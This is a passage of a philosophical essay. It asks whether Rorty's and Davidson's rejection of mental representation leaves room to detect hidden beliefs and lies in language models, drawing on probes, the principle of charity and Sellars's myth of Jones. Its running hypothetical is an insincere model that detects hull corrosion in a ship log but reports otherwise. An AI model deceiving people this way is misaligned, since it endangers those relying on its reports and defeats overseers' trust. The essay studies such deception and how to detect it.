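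Rorty's theory is less convincing where such rules determine what kind of thing a report is about. *After Metaphysics*, a study of these early papers, gives the example of a community in which each person has a beetle in a box and no entomologist may contradict what she says about it. On Rorty's 1970 theory, "I have a whirligig" would then be a report of a mental event. The more natural conclusion is that the community has a bad rule about beetles. Similarly, a rule that protects a model's reports might be evidence only about the company's procedures, not about the model.

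The study also distinguishes two ways Rorty thought talk of the brain might replace talk of the mind. People might stop mentioning sensations because they could explain behaviour just as well without them, or they might keep the word "pain" but trust instrument readings over what anyone said about it. The study objects that dropping the old words would be harmless only if people used them solely to explain and predict behaviour. The same objection applies to lies. Someone who calls a report a lie also withdraws trust from the speaker and may demand an explanation, but a reading on a "deception direction" has neither effect until people decide what to do about it. By 1979 Rorty had given up the identity theory, calling both its main versions awkward.

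### Whether a hidden belief still makes sense

Critics can argue that Rorty and Davidson make the idea of a hidden belief unintelligible. To lie is to say one thing while believing another. A representationalist can describe this as a mismatch between a representation inside the model and the sentence it produces, which exists even if nothing the model does reveals it. Someone who gives up inner representations seems to have only the model's behaviour and the interpretations that fit it. Radical interpretation is also harder to apply to a language model. The visitor to the harbour could judge from the resident's manner that he meant what he said, but a language model has hardly any manner apart from its words, and the interpreter is trying to find out whether it holds those words true.

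A probe could help with this difficulty. If researchers had a sign of sincerity that worked across many subjects, they could use it where Davidson relied on the speaker's manner, and then check it against the rest of the model's behavior. The principle of charity may also help expose a lie. Suppose the insincere model notices the same pattern of corrosion in a hundred logs from other companies. An interpreter who takes it to be mostly right about such plain matters should conclude that it noticed the pattern in this log too, and that its report was a lie.

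Sellars, from whom Rorty took much of his early argument, told a story in which the idea of hidden thoughts arises in this way. People at first talk only about what they and others publicly do. A theorist, also called Jones, then explains what they do when silent by supposing that something like speech goes on inside them, and later teaches them to report these inner episodes. Unvoiced thoughts make sense in this community because they explain what people do. Rorty thought the story gives us reason to abandon mental representation. *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature* argues that it does not, and that we can reject the myth of the given without going that far. For lie detection, it matters more that even someone who sides with Rorty can still attribute hidden thoughts.

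So giving up representation changes what would count as finding a hidden belief. Researchers would look for a state that normally occurs when a hull is corroded and that affects what the model does when it has nothing to gain by lying. They would also look for something that suppresses the state's effect on the report. They could find all of this before the model had revealed the lie. A representationalist would add that the state represents the hull as corroded, but would need the same evidence to show that the model was lying.

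Suppose, however, that the two models would give the same answers in every possible situation, including those in which nobody was checking. Unless their histories differed, Davidson would have to ascribe the same beliefs to both, and the critics are right that he could not then say one of them was lying. The difference between the models would still matter to anyone who wanted to repair them, even though the company would send the same corroded ship to sea on either model's advice. The sincere model needs better training in reading logs, whereas the insincere one already detects the corrosion and needs different rewards. Rorty can accept this as a difference in causes that affects what people should do. Davidson would have to either count a model's response to retraining as part of how it uses words, or say that the difference, though useful to know, is not a difference in what the models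 believe.
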